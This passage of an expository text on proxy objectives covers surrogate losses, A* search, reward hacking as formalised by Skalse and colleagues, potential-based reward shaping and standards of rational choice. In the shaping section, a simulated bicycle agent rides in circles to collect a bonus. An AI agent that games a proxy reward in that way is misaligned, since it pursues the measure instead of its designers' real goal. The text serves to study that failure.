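Bao and Sugiyama therefore look for another condition. They call a surrogate calibrated if any sequence of programs whose V approaches its highest possible value also has a U that approaches its highest possible value. For the Jaccard index, they prove that a surrogate is calibrated under the following conditions, where τ is a number between 0 and 1:

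- The penalty is convex and never rises as the score moves in the right direction.
- Just above a score of zero, the penalty falls at most τ times as steeply as it does just below.
- The highest possible value of V is at least τ.

These conditions are sufficient, and Bao and Sugiyama leave open which ones are necessary. The corresponding conditions for F1, another common measure, are strict. With τ = 0.33, as in the experiments, V must be able to reach about 0.985. In the paper's main comparison on four data sets, no method had an average F1 above 0.963, so the theorem may not have covered those cases. The surrogate methods still had the highest average on three of the four, so maximising a lower bound can evidently work well without a proven guarantee.

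A proxy can also combine upper and lower bounds. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* aims to train a language model whose answers people prefer to a rival's as often as possible in the worst case over a set of plausible human preferences. The exact objective is hard to compute, so the paper changes it in two steps.

1. It restricts every preference probability to between δ and 1 − δ. This removes some of the worst cases, so the new objective is at least as high as the old one, by at most δ. Maximising it costs at most δ.
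2. It replaces the hard limit on the set of preferences with a price for moving away from the best estimate. Under the paper's assumptions, this lowers the objective by at most ργ_min, where ρ is the size of the set and γ_min the lowest permitted price.

The final proxy is thus at most δ above the original objective and at most ργ_min below it. The spread of the differences is therefore at most δ + ργ_min, and by Csaky's theorem, maximising the proxy gives a value of the original objective that is within this amount of its maximum.

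### A shared ceiling

Sometimes V can't exceed the highest value of U because the scale ends there. Suppose a lenient examiner marks essays out of 100 and never gives an essay less than it deserves. If the best essay deserves 100, it must get 100. In general, if V dominates U and max V = max U, then

V(x_U) ≥ U(x_U) = max U = max V,

so every maximiser of U also maximises V.

However, the examiner may also have given 100 to an essay that deserves 40, and then someone who awards a prize by the marks has no reason to prefer the better essay. With a shared ceiling, max V − max U is zero, so the regret equals the full gap between V and U at the chosen option. The ceiling guarantees zero regret only if V doesn't reach it at any option that is worse than the best under U. This always holds if V has a single maximiser.

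The example that Buckman and colleagues use to show that their bound is tight has this form. There are two options, with true utilities of 0 and 1, and V gives both of them 1. Their bound on regret is 1, and the regret reaches it if the agent picks the option worth 0. (The printed proof breaks the tie in favour of the other option, which would make the regret zero.)

The shared ceiling also explains a feature of two theorems by Cross and colleagues. If U reaches 1, the top of their scale, a V that dominates U can't be catastrophic in their sense, because U's best state also maximises V.

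The same reasoning applies to each perfect state, meaning one with a true utility of 1. If V gives even one of them its full value, an agent might go there and avoid the catastrophe. Dominance must therefore fail at every perfect state for any catastrophic proxy.

This determines how many errors a catastrophic proxy needs. When U takes at least three different values, V must be wrong about every perfect state and about at least one other. By Theorem 4.2, which covers finite worlds, a catastrophic V can therefore pass a test that permits errors on a fraction β of the states if and only if

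β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states).

Suppose the value of letting both trains go straight at the railway junction is 1 instead of 0.9. A proxy must then be wrong about two of the four settings, rather than one, to be catastrophic. If the test also required V to dominate U, no catastrophic proxy could pass, however many errors the test allowed.

The agent could still cause a crash. Suppose V matches the true utility for the three safe settings but gives the crash a value of 1, which ties it with the best setting. If the agent starts with equal probabilities and concentrates on high values of V by the exponential formula described earlier, it ends up dividing its probability equally between the crash and the best setting. This proxy is not catastrophic by the definition, even though the agent crashes the trains half the time and the average true utility is 0.5.

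In the continuous worlds of Theorem 5.1, U always reaches 1, so a catastrophic proxy must again underrate every perfect state, though not necessarily by much. Differences of up to α between V and U don't count in the theorem's test, and the construction lowers the top of U by α/2 or 1/4, whichever is less. With α = 0.02, V can be 0.99 at a perfect state and 1 at the tip of a spike over a worst state. Underrating the best states by one per cent can therefore be enough to remove the ceiling's protection against catastrophe.

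### A* search

A* (pronounced "A-star") finds the shortest route through a network, even though it relies on estimates that are too optimistic. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published it in 1968, after working on a robot that had to plan its own movements.

The firm could use the same idea. Suppose the managers can learn a project's cost only by investigating it. They begin with A, which has the highest revenue, and find that its profit is 1 million dollars. B's revenue is 7 million, so B might be better. They investigate it and find a profit of 4 million. The remaining project, C, has revenue of 4 million, so its profit can't exceed B's, and the managers can choose B without investigating C.

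A* applies this procedure to routes. For each partial route, it adds the distance so far to an estimate, called a heuristic, of the distance remaining. It always extends the partial route with the lowest total, and it stops when the route with the lowest total has reached the goal. A heuristic is admissible if it never overstates the remaining distance. For example, the straight-line distance to a town is admissible because it is never longer than the distance by road.

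Let U be minus the cost of the cheapest complete route that begins with a given partial route, and let V be minus the estimated total cost. Because the heuristic never overstates the remaining cost, V is at least as high as U for every partial route. Take a network with a start S, a goal G and two intermediate places, P and Q. The roads are S–P (cost 2), P–G (8), S–Q (4) and Q–G (3). The heuristic estimates the remaining cost as 3 from P and 2 from Q.

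| Route so far | Cost so far | Estimated remaining cost | True remaining cost | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S–P | 2 | 3 | 8 | −5 | −10 |
| S–Q | 4 | 2 | 3 | −6 | −7 |
| S–P–G | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| S–Q–G | 7 | 0 | 0 | −7 | −7 |

The search runs as follows.

1. From S, A* can go to P or Q. S–P has the higher V, −5 against −6.
2. A* extends S–P to the goal and finds that the complete route costs 10, so its V is −10. S–Q now has the highest V.
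3. A* extends S–Q to the goal, at a total cost of 7 and a V of −7.
4. S–Q–G has the highest V and is complete, so A* stops.

A traveller who committed to P based on the first estimates would have paid 10 instead of 7. The gap at S–P is 5 and max V exceeds max U by 2, so the equation gives a regret of 3. A* avoids this regret because it doesn't commit until its highest-valued route is complete. A complete route has no remaining cost to estimate, so V equals U for that route. The condition that V is tight at its own maximiser therefore holds whenever A* stops. In this example, every unfinished route then has an estimated total of at least 7, and its true total can't be lower. Learning agents can benefit from optimism in a similar way if they lower an inflated estimate after trying an option.

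This argument depends on dominance. If the heuristic estimated the remaining cost from Q as 7 instead of 2, V for S–Q would be −11, below its true value of −7. A* would then complete S–P–G at a cost of 10 and stop without expanding Q.

A limit on the error restores a weaker guarantee. If the heuristic never exceeds w times the true remaining cost, where w is at least 1, A* finds a route that costs at most w times the minimum. Until A* stops, its list contains a partial route along the lowest-cost path, whose estimated total is at most w times the minimum cost. A* therefore can't return a complete route that costs more than this. Programmers sometimes deliberately multiply an admissible heuristic by such a factor because the search then usually finishes sooner.

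## Why the ranking matters and the height does not

Adding a constant to V changes the gap between V and the true utility for every option, but it doesn't change what the agent chooses. A small gap can therefore be enough for a good choice, but it can't be necessary. A good choice instead requires V to rank the options suitably, and this requirement gets stricter as the agent faces a wider range of menus.

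### One menu

On a single menu, every maximiser of V also maximises U exactly when V ranks at least one of U's best options above every option that is worse under U. This guarantee requires little of V, which can rank the remaining options in any order.

Suppose project A had a revenue of 6 million dollars and a cost of 5 million. The revenues of A, B and C would then be 6, 7 and 4 million, and their profits 1, 4 and 3 million. The managers would choose B, the most profitable project, even though revenue puts A and C in the wrong order. If B became unavailable, they would choose A over C and make two million dollars less profit.

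### Every menu of sure outcomes

An agent that uses the same V for many decisions needs it to work on whatever menu comes up. Suppose a menu can be any finite selection from a set of options with known results. Then every maximiser of V maximises U on every such menu if and only if, for all options x and y,

V(x) ≥ V(y) implies U(x) ≥ U(y).

The condition is necessary because the guarantee must hold even on menus with two options. If V(x) ≥ V(y), then x maximises V on the menu that contains only x and y. So x must also maximise U on that menu, which means U(x) ≥ U(y).

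The condition is also sufficient. If x maximises V on some menu, then V(x) ≥ V(y) for every y on it. By the condition, U(x) ≥ U(y) for every such y, so x also maximises U on that menu.

When V(x) = V(y), the condition applies in both directions, so U(x) = U(y). This makes U a function of V, and the condition also makes that function non-decreasing. V can give different values to two options that are equally good by U, since either is a fine choice, but it must not give the same value to two options that differ in U, since the agent might pick the worse one.

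### Every menu of lotteries

An agent that maximises V can choose wrongly when results are uncertain, even if V ranks sure outcomes perfectly. Suppose the outcomes are amounts x of zero or more, with U(x) = x and V(x) = x² + 1. V exceeds U by at least 3/4 everywhere, because x² − x + 1 = (x − 1/2)² + 3/4. V also rises whenever U does, so the agent chooses correctly from any menu of sure amounts. But if it has to choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 9, it takes the gamble, because the gamble's expected V is 41.5 and the sure 5 has a V of only 26. The sure 5 is the better choice under U, since the gamble's expected U is 4.5.

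| Option | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 5 | 5 | 26 |
| Even chance of 0 or 9 | 4.5 | (1 + 82)/2 = 41.5 |

The agent takes the gamble, and its regret is 0.5. The expected value of x² + 1 is the square of the average amount, plus the variance, plus 1, so between options with the same average, expected V is higher for the one whose results are more spread out. The loss can be much larger. The agent would also give up the sure 5 for a 26-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000, and otherwise nothing, which has an expected V of 27 but an expected U of 0.026.

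For lotteries the exact condition is much stricter. Every maximiser of expected V maximises expected U on every menu of lotteries if and only if either U is constant or

V = cU + k, for some positive number c and some number k.

If V = cU + k with c > 0, the expected V of any lottery is c times its expected U, plus k, so both functions rank all lotteries the same way. If U is constant, every option maximises it.

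The other direction takes a little linear algebra. With n possible outcomes, U and V are lists of n numbers, and a lottery p is a list of n probabilities. Multiplying U and p entry by entry and adding the results gives the lottery's expected utility under U, written U·p.

1. A comparison between lotteries p and q depends only on their difference, d = p − q, whose entries add up to zero. Conversely, any list whose entries add up to zero is the difference between two lotteries once it is scaled down far enough. Menus of two lotteries therefore show that U·d ≥ 0 whenever V·d ≥ 0.
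2. If V·d = 0, the same holds for −d. So U·d is both at least zero and at most zero, which makes it zero.
3. U·d is therefore zero for every d that gives zero both with V and with a list of ones. By a standard result, U must then be a combination of those two lists, U = aV + b.
4. If V is constant, so is U. Otherwise some d has V·d > 0, and a negative a would make U·d negative, contrary to step 1. So a is positive, which gives the formula above, or it is zero and U is constant.

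This is close to the result that utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites von Neumann and Morgenstern for that result, which concerns two functions with identical preferences. The guarantee here requires only that every option that maximises V also maximises U. V can therefore distinguish between outcomes that U values equally when every option has a certain outcome, but when the options include lotteries it can do so only if U is constant. Suppose three outcomes have true utilities of 0, 0 and 1, and V gives them 0, 0.1 and 1. An agent maximising V would choose the second outcome for certain (V = 0.1, U = 0) over a 5 per cent chance of the third and a 95 per cent chance of the first (V = 0.05, U = 0.05).

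Dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of the three guarantees. The function V = U − 10 meets all three conditions, although it lies below U everywhere. Revenue dominates profit but fails all three. Its failure on the original menu of A, B and C is also a failure to rank sure outcomes and lotteries correctly, because A, B and C are sure outcomes, and a sure outcome is a lottery with a probability of 1. The function x² + 1 dominates the true utility function and ranks sure outcomes correctly, but it still ranks some lotteries incorrectly.

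### How much of U each guarantee uses

For one menu, all that matters is which options are best by U. For all menus of sure outcomes, the whole order matters, and for lotteries the relative distances between outcomes matter too. Neth finds the same three levels of dependence on U among conditions under which maximising a proxy does harm. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds when every best achievable state has at least one feature that the proxy ignores above its minimum. In Neth's model, maximising the proxy pushes all the ignored features to their minimum, so the agent misses the best states. Minimal Balance still holds after any change to U that leaves the same states best. A second condition, which compares the result with the status quo, still holds after any change that preserves the order of states. A third, which Neth uses to discuss unlimited losses, still holds after any positive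 affine transformation, but not after every change that preserves the order.

The difference between order and distance matters in practice because many programs infer a reward function from people's comparisons of two behaviours. If people always identify the better one, their answers reveal only an order, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call insufficient in environments that involve chance. People who make mistakes can reveal more, because their error rate shows how far apart the behaviours are. In a common model, the chance of picking the better behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in value and β measures reliability. With β = 1, people are right 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 and 95 per cent when it is 3. This inference works only if people's mistakes follow the formula and there are enough data to estimate the rates.

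### Policies as options

When an agent acts over many steps, it chooses among policies. A policy's expected return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to collect it. Expected returns therefore behave much like expected utilities, and the strict condition for lotteries applies again.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a true and a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return J_V and lowers the true return J_U. One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. The proxy gives one point per room. This pair is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair becomes hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and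 bedroom together (2.5) but the proxy ranks it lower. Giving three points per room would make the proxy at least as high as the true reward in both cases without changing the proxy's ranking.

Maximising an unhackable proxy may not give the best policy, because the definition allows the proxy to rank two policies equally when their true values differ. A robot with time for only one room gets the same proxy reward whichever room it cleans, so it may clean the attic even though cleaning another room has higher true value.

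Even the unhackable version becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. If the robot cleans the kitchen with 90 per cent probability and otherwise does nothing, its proxy return is 0.9 and its true return is 1.8. Cleaning the attic for certain has a return of 1 by both measures, so switching to it from the gamble raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The problem remains if we consider only policies whose returns are within some fixed distance of the best.

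Skalse, Howe and colleagues state that a finite set of policies always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that at least two of the policies differ in how often they visit states and take actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' visit counts, treated as points in space, do not all lie on one line. A set of two policies shows why the correction is needed. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy that agrees is equivalent, one that reverses the order is hackable, and one that ties them is constant over the set.

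*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a standard which only a rescaled version of the true reward can meet is too restrictive to separate reasonable proxies from unreasonable ones. Skalse, Howe and colleagues partly agree, noting that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters if the proxy undervalues that behaviour. The objection is fair in practice, but the theorem still holds because a guarantee has to cover unlikely policies too.

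### Rewards that cancel out

A reward that arrives only at a distant goal gives a learning agent little guidance, so designers often add rewards for progress along the way. This is reward shaping. It changes the function that the agent maximises, and a careless addition can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of addition that never does. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

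F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. After T steps, γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing as T grows, and

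J_V(π) = J_U(π) − average Φ(s₀).

The agent's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. As a function of the policy, V is therefore U plus a constant, which satisfies the condition for lotteries. V is higher than U for every policy if the starting potential is negative and lower if it is positive, but the best policies are the same in both cases.

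*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, compares shaping with an ordinary bonus. A bicycle moves left or right along a row of four positions, with a goal to the right of the last one. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, and rewards are not discounted. The bonus version adds 3 to every move right before the goal. The shaping version uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, so it adds 3 to those same moves and subtracts 3 from every move left. The table gives the total rewards from the leftmost position, where a detour is one move right and one move back.

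| Route | True return (U) | With bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| A hundred detours first | −103 | 206 | −94 |

Both versions of V are at least as high as U on every route to the goal. With the potential, V is exactly 9 above U on every route, so the direct route remains the best. With the bonus, each detour adds another point, so the bicycle scores higher on V the longer it puts off arriving. Klassen quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 work on a simulated bicycle. They rewarded their agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. The three-state agent described earlier went wrong in the same way when it stayed in the intermediate state to collect the proxy's bonus.

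The potential works because it subtracts on the way left what it adds on the way right. Without discounting, the additions around any loop sum to zero, so if none is negative, they are all zero. A designer who wants the proxy reward to be at least as high as the true reward at every step therefore can't use potentials to reward progress that the agent can undo. V can dominate U over whole routes, as it does here, only because the proxy reward is lower than the true reward on some steps.

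Shaping can also change which choice is best when terminal states have different potentials. Suppose an agent starts at a potential of 0 and can leave by one of two exits, with true rewards of 1 and 3. If the potentials of the exits are 5 and 0, the shaped returns are 6 and 3, and the agent takes the worse exit. This happens because the leftover term Φ(s_T) depends on which exit the agent takes. Setting the potential to zero at every terminal state removes the term.

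### Which other changes are safe

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal. The idea behind it is simple. Suppose two routes from the same state collect different totals of the added reward, say 5 and 2. If the second route is truly better by 1, the addition makes the first one look better by 2. To be safe whatever the true rewards are, the added reward must therefore have the same total, L(s), along every route from s. The total from s is the reward for the next step plus the discounted total from the state after it, so

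F(s, s′) = L(s) − γL(s′),

which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −L.

The 1999 proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about which moves are possible. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that the result still holds when the designer knows a good deal about them. The designer of a robot for a grid of rooms, for instance, might know that it can't teleport but not where the walls are. Potential-based shaping is still the only addition that always preserves the best policies, as long as the agent could have separate actions to reach any two states that might come next. Since this kind of shaping moves every return by the same amount, any addition that always preserves the best policies also preserves the order of all the others.

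A designer who knows the environment exactly has far more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that V has the same optimal policies as U in a given environment if and only if some function Ψ of states satisfies

expected V-reward + γ × expected Ψ(next state) ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and every action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under U. Here Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under V. The rewards for wrong actions can take any values that are low enough, just as V can rank the inferior options on a single menu in any order.

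That freedom is risky if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in both. A proxy that gives 11 in one and −9 in the other has the same average, so it leads to the same choices. If the first state becomes 90 per cent likely, the proxy's average rises to 9 while the true average is still 1. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that a proxy can have the same averages as the true reward in one environment and take any values in another, wherever the probabilities differ between the two.

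Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials can change over time without affecting the best policy. Potentials that depend on the action are harder to use. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that ordinary shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), which preserves the actions' ranking. A potential Φ(s, a) can shift actions in the same state by different amounts. If two actions have true values of 4 and 3 and potentials of 2 and 0, their shaped values are 2 and 3, which reverses their ranking. The agent must therefore add the potentials back before it chooses.

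One method converts any added reward into a potential that depends on time and action. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the agent's first action then stays optimal, but its later actions may not. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a different remedy, in which the designer gradually reduces the added reward during training so that the agent ends up maximising the original reward.

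If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can only help by changing how the agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives only the original rewards but starts with the potential included in its estimates of what its actions are worth. Good initial estimates can save the learner a lot of time, so their height can matter during learning even when it doesn't affect which policy is best.

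## What it can mean to be rational with respect to the true utility

So far, an agent has counted as rational with respect to U only if it maximises U, or expected U when results are uncertain. Uncertainty leaves room for more lenient standards, and an agent that maximises a dominating V sometimes meets them. (Whether it was rational to adopt V in the first place is a separate question.)

Suppose a walker has four options whose true utility depends on the weather, and the chance of rain is 0.3.

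| Option | U in rain | U in sun | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Hat | 1 | 2.5 | 2.05 |
| Leaky umbrella | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |

Let U(a, s) be the true utility of option a in state s. V now dominates U if V(a, s) ≥ U(a, s) for every option a and state s.

### Three standards

The strictest standard is to maximise expected U under the right beliefs, which here means taking nothing. But "right" is ambiguous. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call a learning agent's action perfectly rational if it maximises the true value function, even if the agent doesn't know that function. They contrast this with the view that an agent can be rational relative to its own beliefs but act badly by objective standards. If the forecast is 0.3 but the real chance of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella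 is worth 2.6 and taking nothing is worth only 1.6, so a walker who trusts the forecast and takes nothing is rational only in the subjective sense. From here on the forecast is correct, so the two views agree.

A more lenient standard requires only that some belief justifies the choice. If the chance of rain is r, taking the umbrella is worth 2 + r and taking nothing is worth 4 − 4r, so any belief that r is at least 0.4 justifies taking the umbrella. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) extends this idea to games, where the uncertainty is about what other players will do. It argues that rationality alone can't rule out any of the strategies it calls "rationalizable".

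One can also require only that the walker avoid strictly dominated options. The leaky umbrella is strictly dominated because the sound one is better in both rain and sun. No single option beats the hat in both, since the sound umbrella is worse in sun and taking nothing is worse in rain. But the walker could toss a coin between the sound umbrella and nothing. This *mixture* averages 1.5 in rain and 3 in sun, against 1 and 2.5 for the hat, so it strictly dominates the hat.

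When every option has a known result, there is only one possible state, and any option with less than the highest U is worse in that state than some other option. The three standards therefore coincide, and the firm's choice of project A fails all of them.

### Beliefs and dominance

When there are finitely many options and states, an option maximises expected utility under some belief if and only if no option or mixture of options strictly dominates it. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, call this the Wald–Pearce lemma, after work by Wald in 1949 and Pearce in 1984.

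One direction is easy to prove. Suppose a mixture gives weight λᵢ to option xᵢ and strictly dominates x, so that

λ₁U(x₁, s) + … + λₙU(xₙ, s) > U(x, s) for every state s.

If we average both sides over the states using any belief, the left side becomes a weighted average of the expected utilities of the xᵢ, and it exceeds the expected utility of x. An average can't exceed every number that goes into it, so at least one xᵢ has a higher expected utility than x. Therefore x isn't best under any belief.

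The converse takes more work. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove it geometrically, along these lines:

1. Suppose x isn't best under any belief. For each belief, list how far every other option's expected utility lies above or below that of x. Each list has at least one positive entry.
2. The list for a blend of two beliefs is the same blend of their lists. The lists therefore form a convex set, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
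3. This set never meets the region where all the entries are zero or negative. By a standard theorem, a flat surface separates the two.
4. The direction of that surface supplies a weight for each option, none of them negative, such that the weighted sum of the entries is positive for every belief.
5. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights describe a mixture that beats x under every belief. This includes beliefs that are certain of a single state, so the mixture beats x in every state.

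For the hat, the umbrella's entry is 2.5r − 0.5 and the entry for nothing is 1.5 − 2.5r. They add up to 1, so equal weights give an advantage of 0.5 whatever the chance of rain.

The lemma would fail without mixtures. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives an example of a strategy that is never a best response, although no single strategy dominates it, even weakly. An option is *weakly dominated* if some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Cheng and Börgers prove a matching result for weak dominance. In finite problems, an option is best under some belief that gives every state a positive probability if and only if no option or mixture weakly dominates it.

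The lemma applies to a single decision, and an observer can misapply it to a series of them. In an example from de Oliveira and Lamba, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1, and the project returns 4 only if conditions are good and the executive invests twice. Investing once and then pulling back loses 1 in every state, so it is always worse than never investing. Yet an executive might rationally do this after receiving good news before the first round and bad news before the second. But rational executives can't do this too often. Investing twice earns at most 2, so if more than two thirds of a large group of such executives invest once and then pull back, the group would have done better on average by never investing.

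### Inflated utility as a distorted belief

Some dominating proxies are equivalent to U combined with the wrong beliefs. Suppose that U is never negative and that V multiplies it by a factor that depends only on the state:

V(a, s) = k(s)U(a, s), with k(s) ≥ 1.

Let p(s) be the agent's probability for state s, and let K be the average of k(s) under p. Define new probabilities q(s) = k(s)p(s)/K, which add up to 1. Then the expected V of an option a is

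Σ p(s)k(s)U(a, s) = K × Σ q(s)U(a, s).

Since K is the same positive number for every option, maximising V under p is equivalent to maximising U under q.

Suppose the walker's V triples every utility in rain and leaves utilities in sun unchanged. Then K = 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, and the implied probability of rain is 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625.

| Option | V in rain | V in sun | Expected V, rain at 0.3 | Expected U, rain at 0.5625 |
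|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 2.56 |
| Nothing | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.75 |
| Hat | 3 | 2.5 | 2.65 | 1.66 |
| Leaky umbrella | 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.56 |

Apart from rounding, each expected V is 1.6 times the expected U beside it. The walker now takes the umbrella, which has a regret of 0.5 under the correct forecast. This choice fails the right-beliefs standard, but it maximises U under a belief the walker might have held, so no option or mixture strictly dominates it. The choice changes only when the inflation factor for rain exceeds 14/9, or about 1.56, so a smaller factor would have done no harm.

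The equivalence still holds after new evidence. Tripling utility in rain affects the walker's choices in the same way as tripling the odds of rain, from 3:7 to 9:7. If dark clouds then appear, Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of odds by the same factor, so the walker still chooses like someone who maximises U but started with higher odds of rain. The harm disappears as the walker becomes certain of the weather, because in any one state V is a multiple of U and ranks the options correctly.

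The assumption that U is never negative matters only for dominance. If some utilities are negative, one can still ensure dominance by adding to V a large enough amount c(s) that depends on the state but not on the option. This raises every option's expected V equally, so the choice doesn't change.

Proxies of this kind can lead to many different choices. If p and q both give every state a positive probability, setting k(s) proportional to q(s)/p(s) has the same effect as replacing p with q, and k can be scaled up until no factor is below 1. By Cheng and Börgers' result on weak dominance, an option can therefore maximise some V of this form exactly when no option or mixture of options weakly dominates it.

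The equivalence also means that an observer can't tell from choices alone whether an agent has an inflated utility or a distorted belief, which economists call the identification problem. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. An observer who assumes money is worth the same to her either way would conclude she thinks his recovery is 90 per cent likely. But she might think it only 10 per cent likely and value a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. Both descriptions predict the same decisions about insurance, but the difference matters to an employer who wants to know her husband's real chances.

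The example goes back to letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, who thought the problem serious but had no solution. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes one that uses a second uncertain fact. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo in a trial. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received, so her bets on the drug reveal her beliefs about it. Say they show that she would think a placebo 20 per cent likely if he recovered and 60 per cent likely if he didn't. Her overall probability of a placebo is 50 per cent, so her overall probability r of recovery satisfies

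0.2r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.25. Her probability of recovery with a placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.1. A placebo doesn't change his prospects, so this is what she believed before the trial.

### A bonus for one option

Other dominating proxies fail even the most lenient standard. Suppose V equals U plus a bonus of 4 for the leaky umbrella in both states. The leaky umbrella's expected V is then 5.3, compared with 2.8 for taking no umbrella, so the walker takes it. No belief about the weather would make this choice maximise expected U, because the sound umbrella is better in both rain and sun. Any bonus above 1.5, the regret from taking the leaky umbrella, would have the same effect.

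The proxy that triples utility in rain treats all the options alike within each state. The bonus favours one of them, so it puts the leaky umbrella first even when the walker knows the weather. If V ranks the options correctly within every state, the agent will never choose an option that is worse than some single alternative in every state, but it may still choose one that a mixture dominates:

| Option | V in rain | V in sun | Expected V |
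|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Hat | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.57 |
| Leaky umbrella | 2.9 | 1 | 1.57 |

This V is never below U and ranks the options in the same order as U, both in rain and in sun. But V rates the hat almost as high as the best option in either weather, so the walker wears the hat, which is not the best option by U under any belief about the weather.

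### When everything counts as rational

A standard of rationality is informative only if some behaviour fails it. Jørgensen and colleagues formalise such standards in causal games, which are models of interacting decisions. Their definition of a rational response uses a *rationality relation*, which matches each situation with the policies that count as rational there. The relation must allow at least one policy in each situation, but it may allow many.

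The standards for the walker can serve as rationality relations, with the forecast as the situation. Under the best-response relation, the walker must take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.4 and nothing when it is below 0.4. A relation that allows every undominated option permits both choices, whatever the forecast. Even a walker who carries an umbrella every day without checking the weather satisfies this second relation, so we can predict little about what a walker will do from knowing that they satisfy it.

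In the extreme case of a constant utility function, every variable in a causal game, even the weather, is a rational agent under the best-response relation. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such a description makes no false predictions but also no informative ones.

| Standard | Options that pass, rain at 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Maximises expected U | Nothing |
| Maximises expected U under some belief | Nothing, umbrella |
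| No option or mixture strictly dominates it under U | Nothing, umbrella |
| Maximises a constant utility | All four |

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least two situations. This excludes the walker who always carries an umbrella, but it doesn't exclude constant utilities, because an agent can vary its behaviour in any way and still maximise a constant. The claim that an agent is rational with respect to U is informative only if we fix U before looking at what the agent does. Otherwise we could always explain the walker's choice of the leaky umbrella with a utility function that rewards it.

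### Is avoiding dominated options enough?

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that rationality requires little more than avoiding dominated options. The usual case for maximising expected utility rests on theorems showing that anyone who satisfies certain consistency axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Manski objects that the axioms concern choices from sets of options the agent will never face. A farmer who wants profit needs to choose well among the crops actually available, and consistency with imaginary choices doesn't obviously help with that.

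Manski concludes that an agent who doesn't know the probabilities should avoid weakly dominated options and may choose any other. An agent who knows them should also avoid *stochastically dominated* options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given level of utility, and more likely to exceed some level. Maximising expected utility is then acceptable but has no special status, and an agent could just as well maximise median utility.

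On this view, the walker who triples utility in rain and takes the umbrella has chosen rationally with respect to U, because neither option stochastically dominates the other. Taking nothing gives a 70 per cent chance of 4, which the umbrella can't match, but only the umbrella guarantees at least 2.

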